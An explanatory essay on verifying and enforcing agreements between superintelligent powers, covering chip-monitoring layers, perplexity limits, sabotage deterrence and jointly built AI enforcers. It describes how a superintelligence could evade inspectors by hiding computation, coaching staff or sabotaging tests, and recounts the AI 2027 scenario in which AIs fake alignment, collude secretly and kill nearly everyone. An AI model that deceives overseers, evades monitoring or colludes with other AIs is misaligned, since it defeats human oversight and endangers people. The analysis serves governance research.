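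A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues describes conditions under which each side would choose to take part. In their version, no side ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the game with 100 units, that would mean at least 40 each after two demands for 60. Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The sides commit independently of each other, so neither can influence the other by announcing its commitment first.
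- A side doesn't expect rivals who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do.
- Each side can verify what the other would have done in response to different commitments, as well as what it actually did.

DiGiovanni thinks the argument may survive without the assumption about independent commitments, but this still needs checking. He also says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which others could exploit. The sides may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on which one to use, although the 2024 result avoids this under its assumptions.

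Even finding out whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be hard. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied improvements that rely on promises the sides can check afterwards. They found efficient ways to decide whether one exists in some settings, but proved that the problem is NP-hard in others, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also yield fast methods for many other difficult problems. A superintelligence could probably handle many particular cases, but getting a rival to join is a separate obstacle.

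DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. He worries more that an early AI, or the people in charge of it, will make a crude commitment that rules them out. In April 2026 he reported that the models he and his colleagues had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether models recommend such commitments.

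## What it costs to monitor an agreement

Once the powers agree to a deal, each has to monitor the others to find out whether they are keeping it. Inspectors and sensors cost money, but that is usually the smallest problem. An inspection may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. A false alarm may start a conflict with a power that kept its word, and the powers may discover a real breach too late to respond.

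### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a power gains G if it breaks the agreement and isn't detected in time, and loses L if it is. If the chance of timely detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative whenever p is above G/(G + L). That threshold is 50% if G and L are equal, 90% if G is nine times L, and 10% if L is nine times G.

If a breach brings victory before anyone finds it, the cheat never suffers the loss L, so even certain detection afterwards would not deter it. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as its thoroughness. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a breach each month, they will catch about 77% of breaches that take 14 months to succeed, but only 19% of those that take two months. If the cheat would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, only the two-month breach is worth trying.

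AI progress may be shortening the time available to detect a breach. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict text they haven't seen. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If the time a secret project needs to pull ahead shrank by the same factor, a project that would have needed 14 months would need two. Better prediction doesn't translate so directly into military power, but inspectors who visit twice a year might already be too slow.

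False alarms make cheating harder to deter because compliant powers are sometimes punished too. If a compliant power has a chance f of being wrongly punished, it loses fL on average, and inspectors must catch at least (G + fL)/(G + L) of breaches to deter cheating. When G equals L and f is 20%, that share is 60%, compared with 50% if there were no false alarms.

Alarms are hard to interpret when cheating is rare and inspectors make mistakes. Suppose 5% of powers cheat in a given year, and inspectors catch 90% of the cheats but wrongly accuse 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 cases, they will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a power that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an innocent party. It could demand stronger proof before acting, but then it would miss more of the real breaches.

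### Why large breaches are hard to hide

An intruder has to avoid detection at every stage of an attack, because the defender only has to notice one. The security researcher David Bianco called this the "attacker's dilemma", reversing what people who work on security often say, which is that an attacker only has to succeed once while a defender has to succeed every time. If each stage carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the defender will notice a 20-stage attack about 64% of the time.

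The same applies to a secret weapons program that employs many people. If each of 500 employees has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. A small program is easier to hide but usually gains less. So inspectors may be most likely to find the breaches that most need deterring.

A superintelligence could weaken both of these protections. It could do most of the work itself, and if only ten people were involved, the yearly chance of a leak in this example would fall to 5%. It could also build where nobody is looking, perhaps deep underground or in space, and use its first machines to make more, so a breach that started small could become decisive.

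Suppose a hidden industrial base starts with a millionth of a rival's capacity and doubles every month. It will catch up in 20 months. If the rival can't see it until it reaches 1% of the rival's capacity, the rival has less than seven months to respond, or less than seven weeks if the base doubles every week. Inspectors would therefore do better to look for the first step, such as the launch that carries the machines into space, than for the finished factories.

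### Inspections that show an enemy where to strike

Arming, like war, is puzzling because it wastes resources that the two sides could have shared. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why states so rarely agree to limits, because a state could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman consider the inspectors' budget negligible compared with the cost of arming or fighting.

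One view is that the main obstacle to a monitored agreement is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but they may also see things that would help their own side win a war, such as the hidden weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example.

In the made-up example below, the inspected side cheats unless inspectors have more than a 50% chance of catching it. The deal gives the inspecting side 0.55, and the inspected side won't offer more. The inspecting side breaks the deal if it expects more than 0.55 from attacking.

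| Sites open to inspectors | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of attacking, if inspections reveal few other secrets | Value of attacking, if they reveal many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One third | 40% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Two thirds | 60% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| All | 80% | 0.49 | 0.76 |

If inspections reveal few other secrets, the sides can open two thirds of the sites or all of them. If they reveal many, no level of access works, because opening a third of the sites leaves cheating attractive and opening two thirds makes an attack attractive.

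Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, the sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors with enough access would see cheating at once. A side that cheated would then do no better than if it had armed without a deal, and the deal can offer it more than that. However, the proof assumes that little arming can happen before the other side gets its next report. An AI that could go from harmless to decisive between two reports would break this assumption. Their model also has no false alarms.

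### Evidence from past arms control

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both Iraq and the United States would have been better off with a deal that let inspectors confirm the suspension. But Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

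The United States couldn't rely on its own intelligence instead. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the 1991 war and most of its biological program for years afterwards, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. In 2002, the year before the United States invaded, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but reasoned that a country so good at hiding things would leave little to find.

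A country that has kept the agreement may still refuse to cooperate because it has other secrets to protect, so it is risky to treat refusal as proof of cheating. Nuclear inspectors do treat refusal in roughly this way, and a treaty could define it as a breach in itself.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement covered only the construction of large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. The superpowers likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side was complying, as they eventually did in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

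Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very expensive rivalries, but not how much of the spending it caused. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of a treaty are hard to satisfy because the other side won't accept inspections thorough enough to reassure them. According to a more optimistic analysis in War on the Rocks, a broader range of cases shows that arms control is possible even in tense times, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

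A power that catches another cheating may also hesitate to say so. To convince others, it may have to reveal how it found the breach, which would make later breaches easier to hide.

### What superintelligent powers could see of each other

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else is near the thing inspectors need to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The plants that produce it are large and few, and their work is slow and hard to disguise. Making the weapons takes less space and could happen at many military bases, so a ban on that step would need far more intrusive inspections.

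Several of the things superintelligent powers would want to count are large. Factories that make advanced chips are few and complex. Big data centers use a great deal of electricity and give off heat, and satellites can detect rocket launches. A power could monitor much of this without its rival's permission.

It is harder to see what a data center is doing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. The same chips can be used to run a medical model or to design weapons. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to look inside the data center, where the company or government also keeps its models, training methods and users' data. AI therefore seems close to the worst case for the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

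Research ideas and the goals of AI systems are even harder to monitor. A better training method can fit in a short document. If the powers let each other examine copies of their AIs, they would face the difficulties with reading AI minds described earlier.

Counting chips also becomes less informative as training methods improve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 from 2022, 10,000 chips would need nine or ten months to do 10²⁶ operations. That is still a large project, but if the same result later takes a hundredth as much computing, 100 chips could achieve it in the same time, and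 inspectors would have to search much smaller buildings.

### Six ways to check how chips are used

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. It draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. The proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
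|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Small projects can hide in the margin of error |
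| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

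The last three are the closest to ready. Whistleblower programs in particular have precedents and need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Engineers would have to design and manufacture the taps and sensors, build tamper-proof enclosures, and set up small computing clusters that both sides can guard. Testers would also have to try hard to defeat these systems before states relied on them.

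Several mediocre layers of monitoring can make a good system. If each of the six layers had an independent 40% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch it about 95% of the time. But a flaw that let a cheat falsify both the chips' records and the taps' data would defeat two layers at once.

A cheat will also look for the weakest part of the system. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

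- The declared models and their outputs come from the work their owner says produced them.
- The declared models, data and code really have the properties the rules require.
- Known data centers aren't doing undeclared work on the side.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

Three perfect checks are of little use if the fourth is easy to evade. For example, a power meter in a declared data center can't measure the electricity used by a hidden one.

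Monitoring on this scale could become dangerous. It would concentrate information about the world's most powerful AI projects, and some devices that verify compliance could also shut down AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### When the cheat is smarter than the inspectors

The monitoring layers that are ready now depend heavily on people, so they could lose the most effectiveness if AI systems do the work being monitored. A secret project with almost no human staff has few potential whistleblowers and few people to interview. A superintelligence could also coach the remaining staff on what to say.

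Secure chips and network taps can work without anyone's loyalty, but only if inspectors find every serious flaw before a cheat does. Superintelligent inspectors might manage that, since each power could use its own AI to examine the devices and refuse any design it didn't understand. The risk of missing a flaw is greatest when one side's AI is a generation ahead, which is also when that side may be most tempted to cheat.

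Physical measurements would probably be the most reliable way to monitor a superintelligence. Any known method of computing on this scale uses energy and gives off heat. A superintelligence could reduce the energy needed or hide the source, but it couldn't use persuasion to lower the reading on a secure power meter. However, the meter shows only roughly how much computing took place. When a very capable power is trying to cheat, an agreement that limits the number of chips in known places should therefore be easier to monitor than one that restricts what the powers run but not how many chips they own.

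AI might also ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Forethought suggests that AI systems could verify compliance without revealing compromising information. Like the boxed copies described earlier, an AI inspector could search a whole data center and report only whether it had found a violation. Both sides would have to trust that it was looking for the right things. Forethought also wants the powers to grow in balance, so that no single breach can be decisive. A cheater would then gain less from each breach, so inspectors could miss more breaches without making cheating worthwhile.

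### A limit that is easy to game

AI companies began arguing publicly in November 2026 about what a limit on AI should measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 2.08 in this example. Pachocki suggested that companies commit not to cross common limits, based on this and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

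A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it reflects better methods as well as more computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers it for this reason. But Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. This was a mild version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and OpenAI decided that publishing was worthwhile despite what it revealed.

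Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and welcoming work on shared measures. The figures included three unreleased models from August, September and November, which inspectors would have missed if they had tested only public products.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable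 model.

The second drawback is that a company could worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing its abilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it may be extremely capable.

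Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues think that to catch it, auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might not know what to count as cheating. A company could have good reasons to train a model to predict several words at once, or to change how it splits text into pieces, and either could make its perplexity harder to compare with that of other models. So checking perplexity, which looks easy, may require access to the secrets that companies most want to protect.

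Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

There is some evidence on how fast progress could continue under a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models whose parameters anyone can download, ability rose about 52% as fast at the same perplexity as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would hold for them, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training.

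A limit could also increase the damage from a violation that is discovered late. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep finding better training methods even if they couldn't use them. A company that broke the limit could then apply all the saved-up improvements at once, and a thief could do the same. They still favor the proposal, because they expect people to notice the worst gaming of the rules and improve them. They would like it much more if it also restricted the buildup of unused methods, though auditors would then have to monitor research as well as finished models.

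Kaplan wants to track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all four measures than one. But an outsider can't tell how much AI is speeding up a company's research without seeing how that research is done, and a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability.

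## How an agreement could be enforced without a higher authority

Detecting a breach doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. When Syria broke its commitments on chemical weapons, Russia vetoed action against it in the United Nations Security Council. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons. Superintelligent powers would have nobody stronger to appeal to, so they would have to punish breaches themselves or build something that made breaches impossible or not worth committing.

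### Repeated dealing

The easiest way to punish a betrayal is to stop cooperating. Suppose two powers deal with each other over many rounds. Each gets 5 a round if both keep their agreement and 1 a round if neither does, and a power that betrays the other gets 9 in that round. Each cooperates until the other betrays it, and then never cooperates again. A power that betrays the other therefore gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. If each round matters d times as much as the one before it, the later rounds together matter d/(1 − d) times as much as the present one. This is at least 1 when d is at least one half, so cooperation holds if each power values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

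The victim also loses 4 a round during punishment, so it will be tempted to forgive, and a cheat that expects forgiveness won't be deterred. A false accusation would also end cooperation for good. Shorter punishments reduce both problems. If d is 0.9, the cheat loses 3.6 from one round without cooperation, which is less than it gained, but about 6.8 from two rounds.

All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the betrayer. Suppose instead that a betrayal has a chance s of making the betrayer permanently dominant, which is worth 10 a round to it, and that a failed attempt leaves both sides with 1 a round. Betrayal is then the better choice if 10s + (1 − s) is more than the 5 a round from cooperation, or when s is above about 44%. This threshold doesn't depend on how patient a power is, because patience increases the weight it gives to future cooperation and to permanent dominance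 in the same proportion.

A pause in AI development could tempt a power to cheat. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by holding back better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worried that a country that cheated could apply these unused methods all at once. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this might give it superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage within a week. A power that feared its rival would cheat in this way might do so first.

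Under Forethought's proposal for balanced growth, each power would retaliate if the other grew too fast. Each would then face many small temptations to cheat instead of one huge one. The arrangement works only if each side can see the other's capabilities, growth stays balanced enough that no single act of cheating wins outright, and both sides care about later rounds. Forethought worries that it may be too fragile, since one new technology could let a power pull far ahead.

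### Staying vulnerable on purpose

A betrayal is also less likely to be decisive if the victim can wreck whatever the betrayer is building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 applied a similar idea by limiting the superpowers' defenses against each other's missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies deterrence to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state aggressively pursues dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks, then attack power plants and chip supplies, and finally launch missiles at data centers. The paper argues that the AI superpowers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

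Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to stop a project before it succeeds, so a state must know when to act as well as how. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this requires clear red lines that rivals can monitor and states that are able and willing to carry out sabotage. It also requires AI projects to have security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to breach.

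Suppose a power expects to lose 0.50 of everything at stake if its rival's project succeeds. A cyberattack with a 60% chance of stopping the project is worth 0.30 to it, so it will attack if it expects to lose only 0.10 from retaliation. If better security cuts the chance of success to 10%, the cyberattack is worth 0.05 and the power won't launch it. A missile strike might still have a 60% chance of working, but if the power expects to lose 0.40 from retaliation, it won't launch one, and its rival can go ahead. If the power expected to lose 0.80 from the project instead of 0.50, the strike would be worth 0.48 and it would launch the missiles.

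So better security can make the threat empty or leave only the most dangerous way of carrying it out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise favors deterrence, says that a situation where only missile threats remain is dangerously unstable. A state that saw its rival's defenses improving would also have a reason to attack while cyberattacks still worked.

Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow China's leading AI company by 25% and later by 40%. Work that would have taken 12 months takes 16 months at the first rate and 20 at the second. China considers going to war to make both sides slow down, but it keeps building. The scenario is fiction, but this effect of sabotage is plausible.

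*Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) identifies a further assumption, that there is some level of progress rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent the development of AI smarter than humans. If the last stage takes a week on existing chips, there may be no such level.

Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis have argued that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* disagrees because security officials will know what is at stake. It adds that if a state lets AIs design their successors with little oversight, it might lose control of them, which would threaten even its allies. This gives more states a motive to interfere, but they might still disagree about when the danger is great enough to risk a war. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the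 debate and separates MAIM into three claims that can be disputed one by one.

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would use an international organization to keep advanced computing vulnerable to shutdown. The organization would concentrate most of that computing in a few secure facilities, where it and every member country could monitor the work and halt it. Giving every member this power is meant to keep the organization from becoming a tyrant.

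Giving many countries an off-switch makes it more likely that somebody will stop a real breach, but also that somebody will stop legitimate work. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 50% chance of acting on a real breach and a 2% chance each year of halting work without good cause. If any one member can halt the work, they will almost certainly stop a real breach, but there is an 18% chance of a needless shutdown each year. If two must agree, the chance of stopping a breach is still about 99%, and the yearly chance of a needless shutdown falls to under 2%. These figures assume that the members decide independently, which allies often don't.

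The plan also requires the leading powers to hand over most of their best chips. Its supporters hope that France, Britain and other countries behind in the race can form a coalition, announce in advance what would make them intervene, and press the leading powers to join. The leading powers might treat those announcements as threats.

The AI Futures Project's plan has a more limited version, in which the powers can undo their progress if the deal collapses. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each rival would hold kill switches for the other's new chips, or the powers would put new data centers in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, where each could destroy the other's data centers without bloodshed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and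 describes the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

A kill switch could also be used as a weapon. If one side secretly disabled the switch that controls its own chips, it could shut down the other side's chips and keep computing. Each power would therefore need to be able to shut down the other's chips even after losing its own data centers. Destroying the chips also wouldn't destroy the AI models trained on them, since copies fit on ordinary storage.

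### Handing retaliation to a machine

A threat to retaliate may fail because the victim would rather not carry it out once the damage is done. A power could remove this choice by building an AI that retaliates automatically. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" launch system described earlier and suggest that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

An AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, absorb its designers' biases, or be manipulated by an adversary. Kenneth Payne argues that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI programmed to assume that states are rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. Automatic retaliation deters more reliably than a human decision, but nobody can call it off after a false alarm.

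Forethought mentions the gentler possibility of an AI that enforces an agreement against the country that built it. For example, a government could put its weapons factories under an AI that refuses any order to exceed the treaty limits. The AI would prevent the breach, so the other side wouldn't have to retaliate. But the government would have to give up real control over its factories, even in unforeseen emergencies. The government might also keep a secret way to override the AI, or build a second set of factories that the AI doesn't control.

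### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how promises could hold even in a single encounter. In what he called a program equilibrium, each side submits a computer program that will choose its action, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose the payoffs are the same as above, but there is only one round, and both sides submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise doesn't. Each side gets 5. If one side submits anything else, the other side's program doesn't cooperate, and the side that deviated gets at most 1.

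Unlike punishment in repeated dealing, this punishment comes in the same move as the betrayal, so it works even if the betrayal would otherwise have been decisive.

Rivals that build their systems separately won't have identical programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs handle this by simulating each other. In an alternative from Barasz and colleagues (2014), each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes such proofs possible even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

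If it were provable that both programs cooperate, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. The programs can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that both cooperate, and so they do. This works for programs written in different ways, and Andrew Critch later extended it to programs with limited time to search for proofs.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs that read each other's code can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. That includes very lopsided deals, so the powers would still need another way to choose a deal. As with the boxed copies, each power would have to show that its code controls its weapons and that it has no other weapons.

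### A jointly built enforcer

The powers could instead build one AI together and give it the means to enforce their treaty. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the American AI, Safer-4, does what its overseers want, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, only pretends to. The two negotiate in secret. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest.

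Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two countries then gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

The replacement process is meant to make breaking the treaty harder at every step. If a country reneges when 30% of its chips run Consensus-1, it has to fight both its rival and those chips. The table shows the strength on each side, using made-up figures. It assumes that strength depends only on chips, that the new chips are as effective in a fight as the old ones, and that the rival starts with 100.

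| Share of chips replaced | Defector that started with 100 | Defector that started with 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 against 100 | 150 against 100 |
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 135 against 115 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 105 against 145 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 60 against 190 |

The stronger power could reassure its rival by replacing its chips first, and it would keep its advantage until it had replaced about a sixth of them. Once it had replaced a third, either country would have 100 units of computing power against 150 if it broke the treaty, because the replaced chips would be used against it. In the scenario, the countries can also start with the most important chips. They don't need to find every hidden data center beforehand, because once Consensus-1 runs on most of a country's chips, it will search for the rest.

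The scheme depends on Consensus-1 having the right goals. *AI 2027* argues that designing such an AI is impossible today but will be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence, since one that can follow its developer's instructions can also follow a treaty. But a government may believe its AI is aligned when it isn't, and at least one government loses this way in both of the scenario's endings.

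In the ending described above, China signs a public treaty that seems to protect it, but the same machinery enforces a private deal between the AIs. Under that deal, DeepCent-2 is willing to let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of space. In the other ending, both countries' AIs are misaligned. They tell everyone that Consensus-1 will want America, China and the rest of the world to flourish. International monitors watch the old chips being replaced and can confirm which AI is running on the new ones, but they can't confirm its goals. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

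Rivalry between the two AIs gives each a reason to look for traps that favor the other, but it doesn't protect humans from a design that suits both AIs.

### How each side could check the design

Earlier in *AI 2027*, the United States and China fail to verify whether China's AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. American diplomats warn that it is and offer to prove it if they can examine its internals, but China suspects a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China can run on its own computers, using older AIs. The tests find nothing wrong, but DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centers and may have sabotaged the tests. Lie detectors don't help either, because each side would distrust the other's, and DeepCent-2 might have tampered with the ones built in China.

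A government would have a better chance of understanding an AI enforcer if it kept some computers and experts away from its own most advanced AI from the start. It could then build its own testing tools and insist that the enforcer be simple enough for those tools to analyze. Both sides may be better off with an enforcer they understand, even if it is slower and less capable than one they don't.

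Hardware is easier to check in some respects. If a supplier had tampered with 1% of the chips, inspectors who took apart 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. But a flaw in the shared design would be in every chip, so comparing the sampled chips with each other wouldn't reveal it. The side with the better AI would have the better chance of hiding such a flaw.

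### Terms that can outlast the transition

An enforcer that ignores all later orders is hard to capture, but it will enforce any mistake in the agreement forever. The powers might not know what resources will matter after superintelligence, and some of the possibilities may not have occurred to anyone.

Contract law deals with a mild form of this problem. For example, someone might sign a long lease on a neon sign just before a wartime ban on lights at night. The law has several tools that let people agree now to be bound by a decision somebody makes later, within limits set in advance.

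| Tool | How the powers might use it | How a stronger power might abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Option | One side may later buy a share of some resource at a price fixed now | It refuses to sell |
| Release when circumstances change drastically | A duty lapses if new technology makes it pointless | It claims that its own rise is the change |
| Broad standard | The treaty promises "a fair share" instead of a number | It insists on its own reading of "fair" |
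| Renegotiation | Certain events oblige the sides to agree on new terms | It threatens to walk away |
| Binding decision by a third party | An arbitrator settles what the terms require | It picks the arbitrator or ignores the ruling |

These tools work today because courts enforce them. Consensus-1 could replace the courts if its designers let it interpret broad terms and accept changes that both sides approve. Each side could then veto amendments, which would protect the weaker side but could also prevent the correction of an obvious mistake.

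### Merging goals

The new AI could pursue some combination of the two sides' goals, as in the merger Dai suggested, instead of policing a treaty.

Adding two goals together with weights, the obvious way to combine them, can give strange results. Suppose A values Earth at 40 and space at 60, while B values Earth at 5 and space at 95. If they divide both equally, each gets 50. Both do better if A takes Earth and a third of space, which gives A 60 and B about 63. But an AI that maximizes the sum of the two goals with equal weights will give A only Earth and B all of space, because B values space more than A does. A then gets 40, less than from an equal division. If A's weight rises to 62%, the AI gives A everything.

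No choice of weights makes the new AI prefer the 60–63 division to the others. At a weight of about 61%, it is indifferent to how space is divided, and at any other weight it gives all of space to one party. The powers could avoid this by writing the division into the AI's goals.

AIs might also merge for reasons unrelated to a treaty. In an essay he calls wildly speculative, Beren Millidge (2026) asks whether separate minds would survive if AIs could easily copy, edit and share parts of themselves. In his simplest model, the number of minds with a given design is proportional to e^(βS), where S measures how well the design performs and β measures the strength of competition. If one design scores 1.00 and another 0.99, the better one outnumbers the other by 2.7 to 1 when β is 100, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 1,000.

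Real competition may leave more room for variety, because a successful strategy often creates an opening for whatever beats it. Whether that preserves independent minds depends on how much of their benefit a single large mind would lose by reproducing them inside itself, which Millidge calls the internalization gap. If the gap is zero, the large mind can get the same benefit from specialists inside itself that aren't independent. Separate minds could still survive if competition were weak enough to leave room for some inefficiency, especially if people had built AIs to value individuality. A varied enough group of minds might also form a coalition against any likely winner.

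Distance would also help, but not within the solar system, where signals reach the outer planets in hours. Empires in the age of sail held together despite delays of months.

Two powers that merged would no longer need to watch each other, but the merged mind would still have an enforcement problem. It would need a very reliable way to align its parts so that none of them pursued goals of their own. Millidge compares this to the way a body suppresses cancer.

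### Settling it before the AIs exist

The powers could leave all these choices to their superintelligences. Torges argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that this might be too late. AIs trained separately by different companies might have incompatible ideas of which deals are acceptable and which threats are credible. Choosing between those ideas would be another bargaining problem of the same kind, because each choice would favor one side. He thought even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis.

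Torges found weak support for this in experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies also found that people cooperated less with players from other cultures than with players from their own, though distrust of strangers could also explain this.

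Developers may find it easier to agree than their AIs would, partly because the developers know less about which arrangement will favor them. They can still see that all of them would lose from a war. Forethought makes a similar case for early deals, but here the developers would agree on how their AIs bargain as well as on what each side gets.

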